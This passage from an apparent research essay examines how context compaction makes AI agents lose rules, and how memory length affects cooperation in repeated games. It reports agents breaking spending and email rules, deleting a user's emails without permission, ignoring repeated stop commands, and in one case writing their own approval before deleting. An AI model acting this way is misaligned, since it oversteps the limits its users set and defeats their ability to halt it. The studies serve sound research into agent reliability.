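Taking away the tool prevented the harm whatever the agent remembered. In this experiment, limited permissions protected the system and limited memory endangered it.

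### Which rules disappear

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens when language models write the summaries themselves. Each run began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the agent received a request to do something that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call for a violation.

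The experiment covered seven models and 1,323 runs under several conditions. When the models could see the whole history, none broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke a rule in 30% of runs. GLM-5.1 never did and Gemini 3.5 Flash did in 4% of runs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 each did in 59%.

Agents broke the rule in 38% of the runs where the summary had dropped it and in none of those where it survived. Another language model judged whether the rule had survived in 405 of the summaries, including some that Chen had tried to distort by planting text in the conversation. Three judges from different model families then rated 81 of these summaries again, and by their majority verdict the rates were 40% and 0%. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary lacked it and in none when Chen put it back.

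The increase in violations caused by compaction also depended on the kind of rule. The table shows the increase in the violation rate for each kind, in percentage points.

| Rule | Increase |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Do not email anyone outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports only through the approved channel | 43 |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Deploy only in one region | 33 |
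| Do not delete production data | 14 |
| Do not read secret keys | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Do not disable audit logging | 0 |

The first five are an organisation's own rules, and compaction raised violations of them by 50 points on average. The other four resemble norms that models learn in training, and violations of those rose by an average of 6 points. A model may refuse to reveal a social security number whatever its context contains, but it cannot follow a company's $100 limit unless the limit is in its context. A safety test that covers only norms learned in training would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

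The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was in the prompt. In a test with three models and the five organisational rules, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses leave untouched. It increased violations by 50 points when the rule was an instruction from the user, 45 when it was a stored memory and 33 when it was part of a tool's output.

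Summary length still had some effect. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. But which text was kept could matter more than how much. Keeping the oldest turn along with recent ones led to no violations, while keeping only recent text led to 38%. A sliding window helped models keep a running sum by hiding their old mistakes, but it is a poor choice when the oldest message contains the rules.

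Most models broke a rule no more often after losing it than when they had never received it. Across all seven models, the violation rate was 30% after compaction and 47% without any rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule more often after compaction, in 59% of runs compared with 37% without any rule, but with 27 runs in each condition this difference may be due to chance.

### Good scores can hide the loss

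A developer who measures only task performance may not notice that an agent has lost its rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on work that can take hours, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding a program from scratch. They varied the number of tokens that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with context windows of about a million tokens, scored roughly the same throughout, even though GPT-5.4 compacted an average of 15 times per run at the lowest setting and only twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

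The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating. The agent had to write an original implementation, could not copy the existing program, and could not use the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary seldom returns in later ones. The models dropped these rules even though the compaction prompt contained an explicit instruction to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist". GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 and never lost all three.

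Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. Task scores hold up because the agent can recover most of what it needs from its own files, but those files rarely contain a request to leave a certain module alone.

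Missing rules did not clearly lead to more cheating. In the rebuilding task, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. There were only 26 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones, which is also inconclusive. Compaction cannot explain most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, because in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

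The 0.6% in the rebuilding task is far below Chen's 38%, probably because Chen ended every run with a request that would break the rule, whereas an agent rebuilding a program may never have a reason to go online. A missing rule causes no visible failure until the agent has an occasion to break it. The full effect can then appear all at once, which makes this a cliff on the measure of gracefulness used earlier.

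### How often side constraints survive

Wang and colleagues measured rule loss over a wider range of conversations and compaction methods. They studied "side constraints", their term for instructions about how to carry out a task, such as showing the user every email before sending it. They inserted these constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average across the methods they tested, only 17% of the constraints remained after compaction.

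The share of constraints that survived varied widely. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the constraints from the first message. On longer conversations, GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 7% and 98%, depending on the compaction prompt and the type of conversation. No method preserved more than 29% of a set of 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems. Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in their coding sessions, but they counted descriptions of the product as constraints, and the sessions came from a different harness and different models.

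Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarisation. For one method, labelling a constraint as important raised survival in agent conversations from 24% to 38%. Constraints also survived more often when they came near the end of a conversation or when the conversation was shorter. In agent conversations with only 10,000 tokens to summarise, about 90% survived. Summaries of short and long conversations were about the same length, so a longer conversation left less room for each detail.

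### Summer Yue's inbox

In a well-known case from February 2026, an agent appeared to lose a rule it had been given. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source harness OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway.

Yue's explanation, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, was that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. She was not sure this was the only cause. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something.

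Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

Compaction cannot explain everything that happened. A screenshot shows that Yue told the agent to stop three times in three minutes and that it continued. By Yue's account, the compaction had already happened, so it had not removed these messages. Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent. Mateusz expected bounded systems to be easier to stop, but this one was still hard to interrupt after losing part of its memory.

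Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, a mailbox of 460 emails and a similar instruction to suggest deletions but wait for permission. The harness compacted the history when it reached 100,000 tokens, using a prompt that OpenClaw also uses. The researchers ran this setup 20 times and continued each session in five ways, with short messages such as "Continue" that did not authorise deletions.

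The agent deleted nothing before compaction. The constraint survived in only 5 of the 20 summaries, although the prompt included a section for constraints and preferences. After compaction, the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint. The deletion rate was 37% when the constraint was missing and 8% when it remained. This shows that the process Yue described can cause unauthorised deletions, but not that it caused the ones in Yue's inbox.

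### Restating the rules

If compaction removes the rules, the harness can put them back. Chen's version, constraint pinning, stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. With pinning, ordinary compaction caused no violations in any of the seven models. The stored rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. Chen also gave three of the models requests that the rules allowed, such as sending an email within the company or buying something below the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these requests when the rule was pinned, compared with 90% when it was in its original place in the full history.

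Wang and colleagues identified the constraints with a small language model, which read each user message and added any lasting instructions to a list. The harness then attached the list to the summary. This preserved between 90% and 95% of the constraints. On test questions with two possible answers, a model given the summary and list chose the answer that respected the constraint at least 93% of the time, compared with about 54% after compaction alone, which is little better than guessing. Asking the summarising model to preserve every constraint helped much less. In chat conversations, the better of two models preserved 38% this way, compared with 90% for the separate list.

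Restating a rule does not ensure that an agent follows it. In the inbox experiment, a reminder in the first message after compaction reduced unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100 continuations. In one failure, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it called the deletion tool while asking for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails. Chen's agents made only one decision after compaction, whereas the inbox agent continued for many turns, sometimes from a summary that described deleting emails as the task. A single reminder may also lose its effect over time, as it often did in Serval's ledger task, where repeating the correct count before every message worked far better. Wang and colleagues did not test repeated reminders in the inbox.

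### Is the harness to blame?

Chen concludes that this kind of rule loss is "a property of the harness, not the model". If so, it is a software fault that engineers can fix, and we can learn little from it about limited memory. Good evidence supports this view. With the same model, context window and request, the agent obeyed or broke a rule depending on whether the harness had restored it. Restoring it took only a few dozen tokens, which fit in even a small context window. Anthropic's documentation already advises users to put lasting rules in a project's main instruction file, which Claude Code reloads after compaction. But rules that apply only to certain folders go into the message history, which compaction summarises.

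A language model usually writes the summary, so the harness and the model are not as separate as this view implies. Chen had three models summarise the same kinds of conversation, then had each model act on the others' summaries. The table gives the violation rates for the organisational rules, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
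|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 seemed resistant to compaction mainly because its summaries kept the rules. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half of the runs. The acting model also mattered, since Claude broke the rule far less often than DeepSeek did when both used DeepSeek's summaries.

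Developers have also begun to train models to summarise. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to carry out long tasks and write summaries along the way, which raised one model's score on a standard coding test by 6.6 percentage points to 66.4%. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 used the same method. If training rewards only task completion, a model has no incentive to keep a prohibition in its summaries when it doesn't affect its reward, and might even learn to drop it.

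A better harness also cannot protect information that nobody recognises as important at the time. Suppose a colleague mentions early in a long session that a certain server holds the only copy of the payroll records. A list of rules would probably leave this out because it isn't an instruction. But if someone later asks the agent to free up disk space, the agent will need that remark to know that it shouldn't delete the records. Chen's repair works only for rules that the harness can extract and quote. Protecting every remark that might matter would mean keeping the whole history, so some of this risk comes from limited memory itself.

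Chen is largely right that the loss of explicit rules is avoidable. But this doesn't support the idea that limited memory makes failures milder, because the fix exempts those rules from the memory limit.

Models can also stop following prohibitions when the full conversation stays in context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules and then continued a debugging conversation for up to 25 turns without summarising any of it. One rule prohibited bullet points, and another required an incident number in every answer. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included the incident number. Gemma 4 31B followed both rules throughout.

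Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements last, but that conclusion rests mainly on the rule against bullet points. Most of the other prohibitions held up well, and one of the requirements often failed. Models may also treat formatting rules differently from rules about deleting data. One possible explanation for the fading is self-conditioning, where the model copies its own earlier answers, whether they include the required incident number or break the rule against bullet points. Compaction would remove the answers that break the rule, so for a model like this, a short history with the rules restated might be safer than a complete one.

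## Memory length and cooperation between agents

One argument for bounded agents is that a short memory keeps them from holding grudges. The most direct evidence comes from *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the prisoner's dilemma, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated with a copy of itself in 92% of rounds when it could see the last two rounds, and in 21% when it could see the last 80. But in some other games, models that could see no past rounds hardly cooperated at all. Game theorists had already shown in the 1980s that memory limits can make cooperation possible, though by stopping a player from planning a betrayal rather than by preventing grudges.

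### Why a known last round destroys cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below, with player A's first, come from lecture slides by Yue and Mengrui, *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

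Repeating the game can change this, because a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. But suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called backward induction. Each player gets 100 points instead of 300. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in every equilibrium of this game both players defect in every round.

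### Players that cannot count to the end

Backward induction requires the players to keep track of the round. Game theorists model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the other player's action determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

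Suppose a player faces tit-for-tat in a game of four rounds. The table compares some possible plans.

| Plan | Payoff | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | 1 |
| Defect only in round 4 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13 | 4 |
| Defect in rounds 3 and 4 | 3 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 11 | 3 |
| Defect only in round 1 | 4 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 2 |
| Always defect | 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 1 |

Against tit-for-tat, the only plan that beats steady cooperation is to cooperate three times and then defect, which takes a machine with four states. Tit-for-tat cooperates every time, so its moves don't help the machine tell the rounds apart. A machine with three states needs one for defecting, which leaves at most two for cooperating. By the third round it would be back in a state it had already used, and it would repeat the same cycle and never defect.

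The same reasoning works for longer games. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* states that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in a game of $n$ rounds if both players have at least two states but fewer than $n$. These players would gain by defecting in the last round, but they can't tell when it has come. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium, so the memory limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

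Neyman proved a stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). As restated in Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the result is that for any positive whole number $k$, in a long enough game of $T$ rounds, if both machines have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff within $1/k$ of full cooperation. The upper limit can be far more states than a player needs to count to $T$, so cooperation is possible even between players that can count the rounds.

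A later proof by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, outlined in the Illinois slides, helps explain how limited memory can sustain cooperation. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, called a business card, and both must periodically reproduce the two cards in combined form. Between these tests they cooperate. If either deviates, the other defects for the rest of the game. Remembering the cards uses up states that a player could otherwise use to plan a late defection.

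This kind of cooperation is brittle. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that it depends on patterns complex enough to use up the machine's computational power, and that it collapses under noise. A single misread move in a business card could end cooperation for good. Cooperation also disappears when the players have enough memory. Neyman shows that if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a high enough rate, the equilibria are the same as for players with no limit on states, which means constant defection.

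A difference in memory between players can matter little unless it is enormous. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Results by Ben-Porath, which Neyman reviews, show that a large machine with $n$ states can roughly break even in the long run against a much larger one, as long as the larger machine's size grows more slowly than exponentially with $n$. If the larger machine has well over $2^n$ states, it can detect the smaller one's pattern and win almost every round.

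### When memory has a price

A game can also deduct points for memory instead of strictly limiting it. Counting the rounds takes memory and gains a player only one extra point, in the last round. If the deduction is 0.2 points per bit, a counter of more than five bits loses more than it gains, so a player in a game of more than 32 rounds does better with plain tit-for-tat. According to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), any deduction for memory makes tit-for-tat the better choice if the game is long enough. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use deductions of this kind to explain why people cooperate in experiments where standard theory predicts they will defect.

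The argument works even if only one player loses points for using memory. That player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over 100 rounds, the tit-for-tat player gets 297 points before the deduction for memory and the other gets 301, compared with 100 each under constant defection. This is a graceful failure, since the betrayed player gets only three points fewer than it would if both cooperated in every round.

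But penalizing memory can also destroy cooperation, as Muhammad and Joseph (2026) show in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*. They consider infinitely repeated games in which players lose some payoff each round for every state in their strategy. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. While the threat of punishment keeps both cooperating, neither uses the state that punishes. Either player can therefore raise its payoff by switching to a one-state strategy that always cooperates, but the other can then exploit it by defecting every time.

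Cooperation can survive if the players use their defecting states at the start. In Muhammad and Joseph's solution, both machines defect for a fixed number of rounds, as a kind of password, and then cooperate. A wrong move sends the other machine back to the beginning. With the payoffs above, one round of defection is enough. A pair of these two-state machines earns 3 points each per round in the long run. A machine that always defects earns only 2.5 against one of them, because it alternates between 1 and 4. The second state is worth having if the penalty for it is no more than 0.5 points per round. With a larger penalty, no equilibrium produces lasting mutual cooperation.

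This solution works only if players cannot replace their machines during the game. If they can, each will drop the password state as soon as the opening is over. Muhammad and Joseph prove that mutual cooperation then fails under any positive penalty for memory. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already reached this conclusion for players who care about memory only when two machines earn the same payoff.

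### How much memory forgiveness takes

The players in these examples never defect by accident. Suppose instead that two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting indefinitely. Each now averages 2 points per round instead of 3. A player who defects only after two defections in a row would keep cooperating after a single accident, but this rule requires remembering two rounds instead of one. More memory can therefore make a player more forgiving.

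Theoretical models give different answers on whether memory helps cooperation. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society* describes research in which strategies that consider more of a partner's past can stabilise cooperation. *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, 2012) presents a case in which players on a network cooperate more with a strongly limited memory than with a larger one. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) reports that players with more complex strategies often lose out to players with simpler ones, although the group does best when everyone uses the complex ones.

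In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how memory length affects cooperation between people. They had 368 students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a random anonymous partner each round. A screen showed what the two players had done in their most recent encounters with each other. It showed between zero and four encounters, depending on the session, much as a harness limits how much history a language model can see.

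Cooperation began at about 50% in every session. It fell to about 10% in the sessions without any history, but in those with a history it dipped and then recovered to more than 50%. The rate was highest, at about 60%, with a memory of two encounters, which was significantly higher than with no memory or a memory of four.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. Most students cooperated if their partner had usually done so, and a longer record of mutual cooperation made them less likely to risk the relationship by defecting. But past defections influenced them more than past cooperation, and this imbalance grew with the length of the record. In the model Ma and colleagues fitted to the results, a student who remembers two encounters cooperates 91% of the time if the partner always cooperated and 80% if the partner did so half the time. With four encounters, these rates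 are 99% and 76%. Longer memory therefore stabilises a good relationship but makes a mixed one harder to repair. The model predicts that cooperation would decline further with longer memories, which the experiment did not test.

### The memory-curse experiments

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on seven language models, with far longer histories and four games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the fourth game, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price. Whoever names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

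Two or three copies of the same model played each game for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave a high chance, such as 99%, that another round would follow, so the agents could not reason backwards from a known last round. The prompt also included instructions to aim for long-term rewards and to reason in writing before each move. The researchers varied the number of past rounds an agent could see (the history length) from 0 to 80 and ran each setting three times.

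The table gives cooperation rates, in per cent, for six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Game and model | 0 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Public goods, Gemma-3-12B | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
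| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Trust, GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Trust, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect that Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. When the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation in these 18 fell by between 3 percentage points (Mistral-7B in the trust game) and 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game), and by more than 20 points in 15 of them. In the other ten, including five of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stayed near or above 95% at almost every history length of two rounds or more.

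Agents with no memory usually cooperated less than agents with a long one. Without history, every model cooperated in at most 15% of rounds in the trust game, and every model except Mistral-7B contributed in at most 12% of rounds in the public goods game. An agent that cannot see what its partner did cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates without history were higher but ranged from 3% to 82%.

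Very short memories were also unreliable. Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good with one round of history, but contributed 74% of the time with two. In the trust game, adding a second round of history cut Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in half. A designer who wanted the benefits of a short memory would have to find the right length for each model and game, and an error of one round could eliminate most of the cooperation.

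The decline at longer memory lengths could be sudden too. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 85% of rounds with three rounds visible and in 36% with five. Results could also vary widely between runs of the same setting. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the traveller's dilemma averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Three runs would give figures like these if agents cooperated in almost every round of one run and almost no rounds of the other two.

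### Why longer histories reduced cooperation

Liu and colleagues suggest that one defection provokes another, and that both remain visible to the model as long as the history includes them. As the record fills with defections, the model becomes more likely to continue the pattern. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the record also contains other agents' moves.

To test whether the content of the history mattered or only its length, they kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though it recovered less when they left in more real rounds. A long prompt alone therefore cannot explain the loss of cooperation. But besides removing bad memories, the test gave the agents 78 false reasons to trust each other. Forgetting would not do that, so the test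 probably overstates how much forgetting could help.

Another experiment paired agents that could see 2 rounds with agents that could see 80. In the trust game, these mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs in which both agents had short memories, mainly because of the agent with the long memory. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the agent with the short memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. In the public goods game, each additional agent with a long memory reduced the group's welfare. When only one agent had a short memory, it still cooperated more than the other two, by 33 percentage points with GPT-OSS-20B.

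Liu and colleagues treat the short memory as a form of forgiveness, and it did work that way for the group. But the agent kept cooperating with partners who often defected, and in a social dilemma a cooperator earns less than a partner who defects in the same round. A partner that knew how soon the agent forgets could time its defections accordingly. Exploiting others doesn't require a long memory, since some strategies that remember only one round can extort a partner.

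It is less clear whether agents with long memories held grudges. Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning. Defensive words, such as "betray" and "risk", were about as frequent with long histories as with short ones. Cooperative words, such as "trust" and "sustain", were rarer with long histories, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. This suggests that the agents mostly stopped planning for mutual benefit, without becoming more suspicious. Some stronger models mentioned past defections in up to about 90% of their reasoning and still cooperated.

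Written reasoning usually made the curse worse, whereas in the running-sum task described earlier, models trained to reason were unaffected by their earlier mistakes. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 visible rounds cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in only 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. That is the largest difference Liu and colleagues report, and they chose the most extreme game for each model. They note that the written reasoning often lists past defections, which may make it easier to justify another. Removing the reasoning did not always help. In the same game, full cooperation earns 10 points and none earns 4. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's average reward, weighted towards early rounds, fell from 9.9 with two visible rounds to 4.4 with 80. With reasoning, it fell only to 6.0.

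Finally, the researchers tried to remove the curse by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on reasoning from the public goods game, selecting examples that emphasised long-term benefits. The table shows the model's cooperation rates with 80 visible rounds.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
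| Trust | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The improvement carried over to three games not in the training data, although at some history lengths, 12% to 25% of runs of the traveller's dilemma still collapsed into undercutting. Liu and colleagues conclude that forward-looking reasoning protects against the curse. However, 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. An unconditional cooperator would score just as well against copies of itself, but other agents could easily exploit it.

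Even with this doubt, the result weakens the case for short memories. A fine-tuned model with a long history cooperated more than the original model did with a short one, and the longer history could be useful for other purposes.

### Different partners and newer models

In the main experiment, every agent played against copies of itself, but deployed agents will often deal with different models and changing partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models against one another and found that repeating a game produced far less cooperation when partners varied. The most effective mechanisms were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on their actions, and mediators, which act on the players' behalf. A contract can make cooperation worthwhile in a single round, so players don't need to remember past behaviour.

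*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, but most of the language models showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50% when its partners changed. These experiments and the memory-curse experiments used different designs, so comparing them does not show whether the memory curse would be stronger or weaker when partners change.

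The memory-curse experiments used seven open-weight models, all with at most about 120 billion parameters and well behind the strongest models of late 2026. There appears to be no published replication that varies the history length for current frontier models. The closest evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models, including several leading ones from early 2026, in ten-round games with the full history in view. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so models can differ widely even with equally long histories. However, ten rounds are too few to reveal a curse that might develop over 80.

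However, Affonso's games had a known last round, and the models responded to it differently. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with a typical 10% to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games in each of the first nine rounds but never in the final round, much like the four-state machine that defects only at the end against tit-for-tat. A shorter history might not have prevented this final-round defection, because a harness can put the round number in the prompt, whereas the automata in Neyman's theory must use their own memory to track the round.

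## Depth of reasoning about others and coordination

Backward induction prevents cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, unless the players cannot count to the end. Similar reasoning can stop two players from coordinating even when neither has anything to gain by betraying the other. The standard example is Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game. In this game, players who reason without limit about what the other knows never take the better joint action, however many messages confirm that it would work.

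### The electronic mail game

In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) presents the game as a story about two generals, here called Ada and Ben, who face an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If both attack a weak enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy gets −2, and one who stays put gets 0. Attacking a weak enemy is therefore worthwhile only if the other general is at least two-thirds likely to attack too.

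Only Ada learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, her computer emails Ben's, Ben's computer confirms, Ada's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails to arrive with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the exchange stops at the first failure. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer sent and decides whether to attack. If the enemy is weak and 1% of messages fail, the two computers send about 100 messages in total on average.

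The argument against attacking starts at a count of zero.

- **Ada's count is 0.** She knows the enemy is strong and stays put.
- **Ben's count is 0.** Either the enemy is strong, or it is weak and Ada's first message failed. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the enemy is strong with a probability of about 99%, so Ben stays put.
- **Ada's count is 1.** She knows the enemy is weak but has no confirmation. Either her message failed, so Ben's count is 0 and he will stay put, or his confirmation failed and his count is 1. The first case is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can only fail if her message arrived.

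Even if Ben were certain to attack at a count of 1, Ada's expected payoff from attacking would be

$$\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}\,(-2)+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}\,(1)=-\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}$$

This is about −0.51 when 1% of messages fail, so she doesn't attack. If Ben's count is 1, he then faces the same calculation, since Ada's count is either 1, in which case she doesn't attack, or 2. The same reasoning applies at every later count. After 50 messages each, both generals know that the enemy is weak, both know that both know, and so on through dozens of layers, but neither attacks. More reliable email doesn't help, because the expression stays close to −0.5 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

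If the generals instead attacked whenever their own count was at least 1, they would fail only when the first message failed. With 1% of messages failing, Ada would average 0.485 and Ben 0.495, compared with 0 for generals who reason without limit. But Ada could do slightly better against this Ben by waiting for a count of 2. Ben's best reply would be to wait for 2 as well, Ada's would then be to wait for 3, and the count they required would keep rising without end.

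The result doesn't depend much on the details of the story. *Faulty Communication* finds that it still holds with more realistic message timing and with more players.

### What a cap on depth changes

Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave this way, and Strzalecki proposed a model to explain why they might not. In the model, every general has a maximum order of reasoning. An order 0 general attacks regardless of the count. A general of any higher order believes that the other general has a lower order than their own, and chooses the best action given that belief.

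In the simplest version, each general believes the other is exactly one order below. An order 1 Ada is certain Ben will attack, so she attacks whenever she knows the enemy is weak. An order 2 Ada with a count of 1 worries that Ben's count is 0, in which case an order 1 Ben would not attack, so she waits for a count of 2. Strzalecki proves that an order $k$ Ada attacks once her count exceeds $k/2$, and an order $k$ Ben attacks once his exceeds $(k-1)/2$, so every two extra orders require one more message. With other beliefs about each other's order, they may attack sooner, but never later, as long as order 0 attacks.

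The table applies these thresholds to generals who share the same order, when the enemy is weak and 1% of messages fail.

| Order of both generals | Ada attacks from | Ben attacks from | Both attack | One attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 51 | 50 | 37% | 0.4% |
| No limit | never | never | 0% | 0% |

So a cap on reasoning depth restores coordination, and a lower cap restores more of it, when both generals have the same cap. If Ada is order 1 and Ben is order 100, she attacks from a count of 1 while he waits for 50. When the enemy is weak, she then attacks alone 63% of the time, for an average payoff of −0.89. She would have done far better if Ben had also been order 1, or if her own reasoning had been unlimited.

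### What the generals have to believe

Strzalecki's main theorem shows that two conditions are enough to remove this problem. Under them, there is an equilibrium in which generals of every order, however high their cap, attack from the same count onward.

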